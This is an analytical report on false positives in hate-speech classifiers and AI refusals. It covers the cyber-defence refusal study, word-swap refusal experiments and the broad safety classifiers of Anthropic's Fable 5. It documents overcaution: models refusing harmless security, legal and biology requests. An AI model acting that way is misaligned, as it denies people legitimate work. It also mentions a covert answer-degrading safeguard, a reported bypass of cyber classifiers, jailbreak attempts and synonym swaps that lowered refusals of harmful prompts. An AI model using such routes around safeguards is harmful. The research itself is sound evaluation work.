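Adapting a functional test to another language takes more than translation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, including Arabic and Mandarin, drops the tests of reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents, and rewrites the spelling tests for non-Latin scripts. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used this collection of 36,582 texts to test an early language-model moderator.

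*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to Southeast Asian languages and newer models. In Tamil, Google's Gemini recognised 93% of implied insults, OpenAI's o3 79% and DeepSeek 29%. They recognised 99%, 88% and 77% of direct threats, respectively. These figures cover only hateful texts, so they don't measure false positives. Some tests are also very small. All twelve models' scores for Tamil slurs are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that the test had only eight sentences.

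### Limits of outside audits

The texts in *HateCheck* average nine words, and more than two-thirds are hateful. Hate is much rarer on a real platform. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets representing one day of Twitter in eight languages, and only 0.29% were hateful. If hate were that rare and Amazon's service had the same error rates as on Civil Comments, its precision would be 3.4%, down from about 92% in the balanced test.

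On the real tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which Perspective or the other trained classifiers achieved both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 caught most hate speech only by wrongly flagging a lot of other text. Results were worst for non-European languages. Many false positives were offensive but not hateful, a category that constructed tests tend to underrepresent.

Constructed texts make it easier to test rare kinds of content than a random sample does. Most of the hateful tests in *HateCheck* have about 140 texts each. Finding that many real tweets of one kind, such as threats with missing letters, would mean reading an enormous random sample. Röttger and colleagues recommend using functional tests alongside samples of real posts. They also warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness, because it may still fail on sentences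 that the test doesn't include.

Customers' settings are another source of uncertainty. A forum may send posts that score above 0.5 to a moderator and delete none automatically, as Jigsaw advised. A false positive then takes up only a few seconds of a moderator's time. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but its AUC on that dataset was 0.829, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. *Bye Bye Perspective API* adds that Jigsaw had normalised the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a comment on an ordinary website has a 50% chance of being toxic.

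AUC and the word swaps don't depend on any threshold, and both revealed large differences between groups. Most providers gave customers little help in choosing a threshold. Google told customers in its documentation, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

Imperfect scores can still help moderators decide what to read first. About half of the hateful tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' sample were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In 100,000 tweets, a moderator who read the 3,200 with the highest scores would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones, or one for every 22 tweets read. The researchers estimate that reviewing English tweets in order of score and early engagement could reduce users' exposure to hate by 80%, at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

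An audit also goes out of date when a provider changes its model, as Perspective's shifting scores showed. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their dataset comparison and word swaps in June and July 2024, about three months after starting, and got consistent results. That rules out a brief malfunction but doesn't show how the services behave in 2026. They argue that anyone can rerun the queries and use the old audit as a baseline for measuring change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks language models over time in this way.

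Disagreement about the correct label is the hardest problem to fix. When Hartmann's two readers independently sorted the same errors, their kappa was about 0.6. They were unsure of or disagreed with the dataset's label for 23% of OpenAI's supposed false positives and 30% of its supposed misses, so some of the audit's error rates are too high. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out humour and other disputed cases, and their annotators agreed almost perfectly. The remaining texts are easier than much of what moderators see, so failures on them are harder to excuse.

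Word swaps need no labels, but they assume that both versions deserve the same score. That assumption is reasonable for "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", but doubtful for a HateXplain post that accuses Jews of running the government. The accusation repeats an old conspiracy theory, and the version about Christians doesn't, so a service that scores the original higher may be right.

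## Refused requests in a cyber-defence competition

The word swaps in the last section changed only one term in each sentence. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI looked for a similar effect of single words in requests for help with computer security, but the requests they compared differed in much more than one word. They analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

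The study examines refusals by the chatbots themselves, not verdicts from separate classifiers. Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, so declining a harmless one is a false positive. The three models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all date from 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models.

Campbell and colleagues counted every request as legitimate because it came from a sanctioned competition, a proxy label based on the source of the text rather than its content. One student asked for a tool to train a team by trying default passwords across a network. An attacker could have sent almost the same request, so refusing it is a less obvious mistake than refusing to explain a firewall setting.

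### Which requests the models refused

The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The researchers marked requests that contained any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" and "payload". They also marked requests that claimed authorisation, for example by mentioning the "blue team", the defending side.

| Requests | Refused | Compared with | Refused |
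|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related word | 30.5% | no such word | 11.2% |
| Claim of authorisation | 21.8% | no such claim | 11.6% |
| Both | 50.0% | attack-related word only | 28.7% |

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, but none about analysing logs, the records of what a system has done.

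### What an AUC of 0.572 can and can't show

To find out what set off the refusals, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict them from different kinds of information. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a random refused request scores higher than a random answered one, with ties counting as half.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text embedding and annotations | 0.842 |
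| Text embedding | 0.827 |
| Annotations | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and claims of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. Embeddings predicted refusals well, while the keyword features did little better than guessing. From this, Campbell and colleagues inferred that the models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful content, and don't simply match keywords.

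The low score for keywords is weak support for that inference, because the keywords were rare. If w is the share of requests with an attack word, the two refusal rates must average out to the overall rate:

30.5% × w + 11.2% × (1 − w) = 12.2%

This gives a w of about 5%. The following counts reproduce all three percentages.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack word | 36 | 82 | 118 |
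| No attack word | 255 | 2,017 | 2,272 |
| Total | 291 | 2,099 | 2,390 |

A yes-or-no feature produces only two scores, so most pairs are ties. If t is the share of refused requests that contain an attack word, and a is the share of answered ones that do, then:

AUC = 0.5 + (t − a) / 2

An attack word appears in 36 of the 291 refused requests (t = 12.4%) and 82 of the 2,099 others (a = 3.9%). The AUC is therefore only about 0.54, even though requests with an attack word were nearly three times as likely to be refused. If the models had refused all 118 such requests, the AUC would still have been only 0.66. Adding claims of authorisation, which by the same arithmetic appear in 5% to 6% of requests, gives an AUC of about 0.56, close to the published 0.572.

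Claude refused about three times as often as Llama, a ratio similar to the one for attack words, yet model identity reached an AUC of 0.623. AUC measures how well a feature sorts the whole collection. Every request went to some model, but only one in twenty contained an attack word, so attack words could have a large effect on those few requests without sorting the rest.

The counts do support a narrower version of the researchers' conclusion. About 88% of the refusals involved no word on the list. If attack words caused the whole difference between 30.5% and 11.2%, they would account for only about 23 of the 291 refusals. Something else set off most of the others, possibly words that weren't on the list.

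### Word matching and similarity of meaning

A model that relied only on word matching would refuse a question about how to "exploit" a gap in the market, but answer a request for an attack that avoided the listed words. A model that relied on similarity of meaning would answer the marketing question and refuse the reworded attack. Either could refuse a defender who asks how an attack works, because the question is close in both wording and meaning to an attacker's.

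Embeddings can't separate these explanations, because they reflect a text's words as well as its meaning. A high AUC for embeddings could come from the topic, the task, the student's style or dozens of suspicious words that aren't on the list of 11. "Malware" and "virus" aren't on it, so a request full of such words could still count as neutral.

Campbell and colleagues also examined the ten requests whose embeddings were closest to each refused request. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of answered requests. Similar meaning or shared vocabulary could explain the difference. Students may also have resent refused requests in nearly the same words, which alone would create clusters of refusals.

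*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives more direct evidence for the role of similarity. The researchers removed the openly harmful words from harmful training examples. An invented example, "How do I hurt a kitten?", would become something like "How do I … a kitten?" In the models' internal representations, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these leftovers than harmless requests that they answered. A model can therefore learn to associate innocent phrasing with harm, as the classifiers in the section on abuse datasets did with football.

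In a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data and says the models rely heavily on "surface-level lexical cues". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that refusals don't come from simple matching. The data are consistent with both effects but can't show how much each contributes.

### Problems with the labels

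The researchers used regular expressions to detect refusals. Some patterns, such as "I'm unable to", are fairly reliable, but others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", also occur in helpful answers about security. Advice to switch off a service because it "could be used for" an attack would count as a refusal. These false matches are probably most common in answers about hardening and malicious software, the two tasks with the highest reported refusal rates.

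To check the patterns, three of the researchers read 200 answers and took the majority's verdict as correct. They agreed well with one another (kappa 0.80). The patterns matched the majority's verdict 80% of the time (kappa 0.60), but they marked 50% of the answers as refusals, while the researchers marked only 35%. These figures are enough to calculate how many answers the patterns wrongly marked as refusals and how many refusals they missed.

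| | People: refusal | People: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern found | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| No pattern found | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

More than a third of the detected refusals were therefore false. The sample doesn't quite support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published refusal rates are upper bounds. They call the sample random, but the patterns marked half of it as refusals, compared with only 12.2% of the full collection, so the selection must have favoured apparent refusals.

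Suppose they drew 100 answers at random from each group. About 189 of the 291 detected refusals would be real, but the patterns would have missed about 5% of the other 2,099 answers, or 105 refusals. The true total would be 294, almost the same as the published total. Five misses in 100 answers gives only a rough estimate, so the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 18%. The comparison between groups is more vulnerable to these errors than the total, because false matches and misses may not be spread evenly across tasks.

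The annotation of the requests has similar faults. "Defender" and "our system" both count as claims of authorisation, although "Defender" is also part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus program. One pattern for firewall requests searches for "pf", the name of a firewall program, without requiring word boundaries, so it also matches "helpful". The researchers avoided the Scunthorpe problem for the attack words by matching whole words, and they made an exception for the administration tool PowerShell, but they were less careful with the tasks.

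Each request also went into the first task category it matched, and log analysis came last. A question about finding failed password attempts in a log counts as credential management, and one about traces of a virus counts as malware analysis. Only log questions without such words could count as log analysis, which may help explain why that category had no refusals. The word "exploit" is both an attack word and a sign of vulnerability assessment, so the effects of word and task overlap because of how the categories were defined.

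Some groups were also very small. The published rates imply that only about ten requests contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, and that the models refused about five of them. Ten requests are too few to show that claiming authorisation makes the models more likely to refuse a request containing an attack word. The refusal rate for system hardening would fit 7 refusals out of 16 requests, but it would also fit larger numbers.

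### Removing the claim of authorisation

Campbell and colleagues ran one paired comparison, in which a language model rewrote requests to remove claims of authorisation. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They describe this in their appendix as a test of whether attack words cause refusals, but they instructed the model to keep such words, so the experiment tests only the effect of claiming authorisation.

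Even for that purpose, the rewriting changed too much. In the one published example, "train our cyber athletes" became "enhance our skills", and informal wording became more polished. The researchers also don't report resending the original requests as a control. A chatbot can give different answers to the same request, so some refusals might have disappeared without any rewriting.

The paired result is still better evidence than the comparison of 21.8% with 11.6%, because that comparison involves different requests. Students may have claimed authorisation mainly when they expected a request to sound suspicious, or after a refusal. In that case, the request itself could explain both the claim and the refusal.

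### A test with matched pairs

A matched-pair test would separate the effect of a word from the effect of the request's purpose by changing one at a time. These four invented requests show the basic design.

| Request | Attack word | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Explain this exploit so that I can protect our server. | yes | defence |
| Explain this attack code so that I can protect our server. | no | defence |
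| Explain this exploit so that I can break into their server. | yes | attack |
| Explain this attack code so that I can break into their server. | no | attack |

The first two requests differ only in the word, and the first and third differ only in the purpose. Repeating the set for log analysis, hardening and other tasks would show whether the word's effect depends on the task. Researchers could also add a claim of authorisation to some versions and an equally long neutral sentence to others, to check whether the claim has an effect beyond that of the extra text.

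McNemar's test uses only pairs in which the model refuses one version and answers the other. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the model refuses only the version with the attack word in 12 and only the neutral version in 2. If the word had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Asking each question several times would reduce the effect of random variation.

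Writing good pairs is the hard part because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers had a language model write prompts that should trigger a refusal, then replaced the sensitive target with a harmless one while keeping the topic, key terms and structure. Automated checks left 269 sets of prompts from 384 candidate pairs. This design changes whether a request is harmful while keeping most of its words, so it complements a synonym test.

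### Paired tests on newer models

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight downloadable models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models. They took harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse and replaced one influential word with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by between 3 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts changed the refusal rate by at most two points, so neither rewording nor random variation can explain most of the larger drops.

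Changing a single word can therefore affect refusals even when the meaning stays roughly the same. But Zhang and colleagues searched each prompt for the word with the greatest influence, so the average word matters less. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. Where a suitable synonym existed, a similar replacement also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points, so dependence on single words can cause false negatives as well as false positives.

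The study also suggests that word matching and similarity of meaning are compatible explanations. The researchers added 24 harmful words to 96 prompts and compared the model's internal values with those for neutral words of the same length. Most of the harmful words shifted the values in much the same direction, and artificially pushing the values in that direction raised the refusal rate. A harmful word seems to move the whole request towards a region associated with refusal, which is close to what Campbell and colleagues suggested.

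The model may also reinterpret the request. When the researchers added strongly weighted words to 20 harmless prompts, one model's refusal rate rose by 37 points. In almost all the refusals, the model treated the unrelated word as part of the request.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested how claims of authority affect refusals. They gave four small models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. Each statement significantly increased refusals in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly refused anything either way.

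They also asked the models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. With the court statement, Llama's refusal rate for the English versions rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, but Gemma's stayed below 1%. The comparison did not include a neutral opening sentence as a control, so the extra text alone may explain part of the effect. Still, the result makes it more plausible that claims of authorisation caused some of the refusals in the competition.

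Stating a purpose can also help a model refuse correctly. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes a test of eight models on paired versions of requests for help with misconduct. Spelling out the facts that the requested text would conceal raised the refusal rate from 49% to 65%, and adding the user's personal motive raised it from 55% to 63%. These details made the misconduct clearer, whereas a lawyer's job title doesn't make a harmless question harmful.

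A change that seems irrelevant to a request's meaning can have a large effect on whether it is refused. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes an experiment with Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, that included 36 pairs of harmless requests to look up a colour code. The requests in each pair differed only in the identifiers for the items. The service refused 34 of the original requests on cybersecurity grounds, but only nine of the versions with substitute identifiers. In all 25 pairs with different outcomes, it refused the original. Bronder ran this comparison to fix a problem with his experiment, and it missed his targets for usable answers, so he warns against drawing general conclusions about how the safeguards work.

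Tests of current models on actual security work suggest that the type of task also matters. *CyberDualEval* (2026) compares requests to analyse a software flaw with requests to write code that demonstrates or exploits it. Five of the seven commercial models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request for such code, including 157 that the benchmark rated as lower-risk. GPT-6 Astra refused only five requests for analysis. This pattern looks more like a rule about tasks than a reaction to individual words, but the benchmark doesn't pair requests that differ by a single word.

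Zhang and colleagues' synonym test needs only a model's answers, so researchers could run it on current commercial models without access to their internal values. They could use the competition's requests and vary the word, task and purpose separately.

### Authorisation that a model can't check

Even a perfect test would not settle how much weight a model should give a claim of authorisation. An attacker can also type "I'm on the blue team", so a model that trusted the phrase would be easy to fool. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical content instead of its stated intent. Their criteria include how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. Under this approach, an unverified claim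 would not affect the decision.

Campbell prefers that the surrounding system confirm a user's authority, rather than have the model rely on text in the prompt. The two proposals are compatible, because a provider could judge most requests by content and verify the identity of users who need riskier help.

Defenders may need that help urgently. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites a report by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, about investigating an attack on its own systems. Commercial models blocked requests to analyse evidence from the attack, so its staff ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, on their own computers.

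## False alarms in Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers

When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it expected and accepted many false alarms. Separate classifiers check each request to the model. If one flags a request, an older, less capable model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two models are the same underlying system. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice about the switch.

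Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened them to cover most requests about biology and chemistry, because it had become more worried about well-funded attackers and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. Mythos 5, for example, could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, a skill that might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

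### Complaints in June and July

Users soon found that the classifiers also flagged simple biology questions. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude switched to the weaker model when asked basic questions about cancer. Anthropic told the outlet that it had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most biology-related queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer for the newsletter asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was also switched to the weaker model.

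Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the model's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Goldman wrote mainly about a different safeguard, which secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about building advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protests, the company apologised and replaced it with a visible fallback. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could be narrower and cause very few false positives. A visible safeguard has to be robust, it said, because people can probe it for weaknesses. By this reasoning, some of the false alarms in biology and cybersecurity occurred because Anthropic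 told users when a classifier had intervened.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new cyber classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

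The biology classifier remained broad, and the complaints resumed immediately. In NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), users describe blocked questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and the main unsolved problems in cancer research. The notice they received said the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe work.

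### Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions had a fallback. This figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, and it is a share of all sessions, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that get flagged. SecurityBrief quotes a security practitioner who mistook it for "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and found far more false alarms in their own company's tests.

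A session can contain many requests, which makes the rate per request lower. If every session had 20 requests, each equally and independently likely to cause a fallback, a 5% rate per session would correspond to only about 0.26% per request:

1 − (1 − 0.0026)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

An average over all sessions can also hide a very high rate for some users. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sessions are about biology, and those 40 are the only ones that cause a fallback. The overall rate is 4%, but a biology teacher never gets an answer from Fable 5. So Anthropic's figure and the users' complaints can both be accurate.

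Questions on specialist subjects triggered the classifiers more often. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge in many fields.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. The classifiers let a request through only if it looks clearly safe, so they should still catch a harmful one that looks slightly safer than it is. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

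The margin also gives some protection against people who try to trick the classifiers. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer may get only a borderline task past them, not a seriously dangerous one. Anthropic argued that this happened in the Amazon case. The reported technique gave access to routine defensive work, and several weaker models could produce the same results.

A simple comparison of costs shows when a margin is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and C the cost of needlessly withholding Fable 5's answer from a harmless user. Blocking costs less on average if:

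p × H > (1 − p) × C

The developer should block a request when p > C / (C + H), where p is the chance that the request is harmful, C is how bad a needless block is, and H is how bad a harmful answer is. If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the blocked requests near that threshold would be harmless.

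A fallback lowers C, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Halving C in this example roughly halves the threshold, to 0.005%, which justifies a larger margin. The calculation assumes that the weaker model can't cause the same harm. It also requires a reasonable estimate of H, which is very hard to get for an event such as a biological attack.

### Four categories of cyber request

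After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. In the list, "dual use" means work that can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block all |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
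| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | debugging, log analysis, installing security patches | allow |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and extends into the benign one. Anthropic wants to allow benign requests, so it regards any blocks in that category as likely false positives.

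The boundaries depend more on the task than on its vocabulary. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, while fixing a bug in it is prohibited. "Explain what this malware does" and "Explain why this malware doesn't work" share most of their words, but the second may come from someone who wants to repair the malware. Log analysis and defensive configuration, two of the tasks in the student cyber-defence competition, are also on the benign list.

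For high-risk work, the policy blocks professionals and criminals alike, because a classifier can't check who is asking or whether they have permission.

### Why a harmless request gets blocked

A user whose harmless request falls back may have run into any of three problems, which the notice doesn't distinguish. These examples are invented.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a professional tester asks for an exploit | change the policy or verify the user |
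| Safety margin | a programmer asks for help with an ordinary bug in login code | shrink the margin or train a more accurate classifier |
| Misreading | a question about antivirus software is taken for one about disease | add training examples of the word's other meaning |

A policy block can be correct even when the user doesn't welcome it. A margin block is a false positive that the developer has chosen to accept. In a misreading, the classifier misidentifies the subject of the request, like the filters that treated "CP" in a charity's name as an abbreviation for child pornography.

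Anthropic's descriptions of the biology classifier don't always distinguish intended policy from safety margin. At launch, Anthropic presented fallback on most biology requests as the intended coverage. By August, it described the same coverage as a safety margin with many false positives. A question about cancer was therefore either correctly blocked or a false alarm, depending on whether the standard was the temporary rule against most biology or the lasting aim of preventing dangerous research. Anyone reporting a false-positive rate for the launch version has to specify which standard they used.

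### Does it act like a keyword filter?

The practitioner in SecurityBrief complained that terms central to defensive work, such as "CVE" (a publicly catalogued software flaw), frequently triggered a fallback. People who made similar complaints about "cancer" and "protein" were in effect accusing the system of acting like a keyword filter. Anthropic, however, describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems trained to tell safeguarded content from permitted content.

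These accounts are compatible. The classifier in the football study was a trained neural network, and it still treated a harmless topic as a sign of abuse. Anthropic trained its classifiers, so they aren't simple lists of forbidden strings, but they could still rely heavily on particular words.

The best outside evidence comes from an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It gave Fable 5 the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a technical fault in the test is unlikely to explain the blocks on Fable 5.

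| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The test's overall false-positive rate was 36%, but that figure depends on the choice of subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, or 72%, and none of the other 60. This is close to the fallback on "most requests" in these fields that Anthropic had announced.

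The false alarms suggest that the classifiers recognise whole subjects rather than look for a few alarming terms. They blocked a question about giraffes in a changing environment that favoured the tallest, which a list of words associated with biological weapons would have missed. A blocklist could catch that question only by including ordinary words such as "giraffes" or "population", and "population" is also common in econometrics, where the classifiers blocked nothing. The classifiers also blocked a question about how many phases can exist together in a chemical mixture.

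These results don't rule out a classifier that relies on words in a less obvious way. A program that adds up small weights for "mRNA", "codon", "electron" and hundreds of other terms could also recognise biology and chemistry. It would make the same errors on this test as a classifier that used the meaning of the questions but applied a very broad rule.

The test's write-up also reports that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, and cites this as a sign that they can't tell teaching from research. The samples are too small to support that conclusion. If both subjects were blocked at the same underlying rate, a gap at least as large as 15 to 11 would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The virology questions were also all exam questions, so the test contained no research requests to compare with the teaching material.

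The zero false-alarm rate on the exam's 15 computer security questions does not contradict the practitioner's complaint. With so few questions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in five. The exam also tests general knowledge, which Anthropic's list treats as benign, whereas security staff ask for work on specific flaws in specific systems.

### What one example can show

A screenshot of a blocked question about caterpillars is good evidence that the system sometimes blocks harmless school biology, but poor evidence of how often, because people post surprising failures far more than ordinary answers.

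The same question can also get a different result within days. "What is protein?" caused a fallback on the Wednesday after the launch, but Understanding AI got a normal answer to it later that week. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier, or the question may have been so close to the threshold that a small difference changed the result.

The classifier may have reacted to something other than the visible question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier chats, files, search results and material from connected services. If someone uploads a virology paper and then asks a three-word question about protein, the checks cover the paper too. Someone who switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback may trigger another one because the original request is still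 in the conversation.

Outsiders could learn more from matched pairs of questions, like those in the previous section. For example, "Which countries does the Tropic of Cancer cross?" contains the word "cancer" but isn't about the disease, while "How do doctors treat tumours?" is about the disease but doesn't contain the word. If a classifier repeatedly blocked the geography question in new, empty conversations and allowed the medical one, the word itself would be the likely cause. The opposite result would suggest that the subject was the cause. Outsiders would need many such pairs to draw a general conclusion, because a classifier might rely on one word and not on another.

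Even then, outsiders would see only the system's final decision. Anthropic says its newer classifiers use a two-stage design, like OpenAI's, in which a more accurate classifier checks only what a small one has flagged. If Fable 5 uses a similar design, its first stage could react strongly to single words without users noticing, as long as the second stage corrected the errors.

The research behind that design suggests that broad coverage, not the use of trained classifiers, caused most of the false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. That can't be compared directly with fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, because the units differ, but it shows that developers can set classifiers of this general type to interrupt very few users.

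### The August repair

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had first rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to allow and block, to describe harmless uses in detail. The rewrite took several weeks and included comments from experts inside and outside the company.

Anthropic then produced new training data from the rewritten rules, retrained the classifier on it, and checked that the retrained version still reacted to harmful and dual-use research while allowing more of the harmless requests.

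The method resembles Dixon and colleagues' use of counterexamples for identity terms. They chose counterexamples by word, but Anthropic started from written descriptions of permitted uses, which can cover questions whose exact wording nobody predicted.

In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Patients, students and clinicians should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

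Some of that work is hard for any set of rules to separate from harmful research. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse. For such cases, Anthropic is relying on access programmes for verified researchers rather than a more precise classifier.

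Noqta (2026), a secondary source, adds that total fallbacks on the Claude.ai website fell by 67%. If biology fallbacks there fell by the same 85% and other fallbacks stayed constant, biology must have caused about 79% of all fallbacks before the update:

0.67 / 0.85 ≈ 0.79

After the repair, one classifier would have caused about 36% of the remaining false alarms. The problem was concentrated in that classifier, which helps explain why one repair made such a difference.

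False alarms then became a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology. As of September 2026, Anthropic's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, while Anthropic warns people who use Fable 5 for routine security tasks to expect frequent fallbacks. The page also applies to Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 that month. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer begins, but not for cyber requests blocked at the same point.

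The remaining biology errors also disrupt users less than before, because flagged biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* notes that the safeguards were on when the company tested the new model, and that they probably lowered its scores.

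### What Anthropic published about missed harm

A drop in fallbacks can't show whether the classifier became more accurate. Suppose 1,000 biology requests caused a fallback before the update, and 100 of them were dual-use or harmful. Both outcomes below would be an 85% reduction.

| Fallbacks | Harmless | Dual-use or harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After, with nothing missed | 50 | 100 | 150 |
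| After, with 30 missed | 80 | 70 | 150 |

If the new classifier misses nothing that the old one caught, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that the new rules permit. Otherwise, part of the improvement comes from letting through requests that it should have flagged.

Anthropic says the classifier is now better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The announcement's illustration also shows the boundary moving so that fewer harmless requests fall inside the margin. Better discrimination can reduce false positives without lowering recall, but moving the threshold alone normally can't. Anthropic doesn't give recall for either version and says only that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

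More is public about how well the classifiers resist deliberate attack, especially the cyber classifiers. By launch, outside testers in a prize scheme had spent over 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that removes the safeguards across a range of requests, and none had succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Another partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known tricks.

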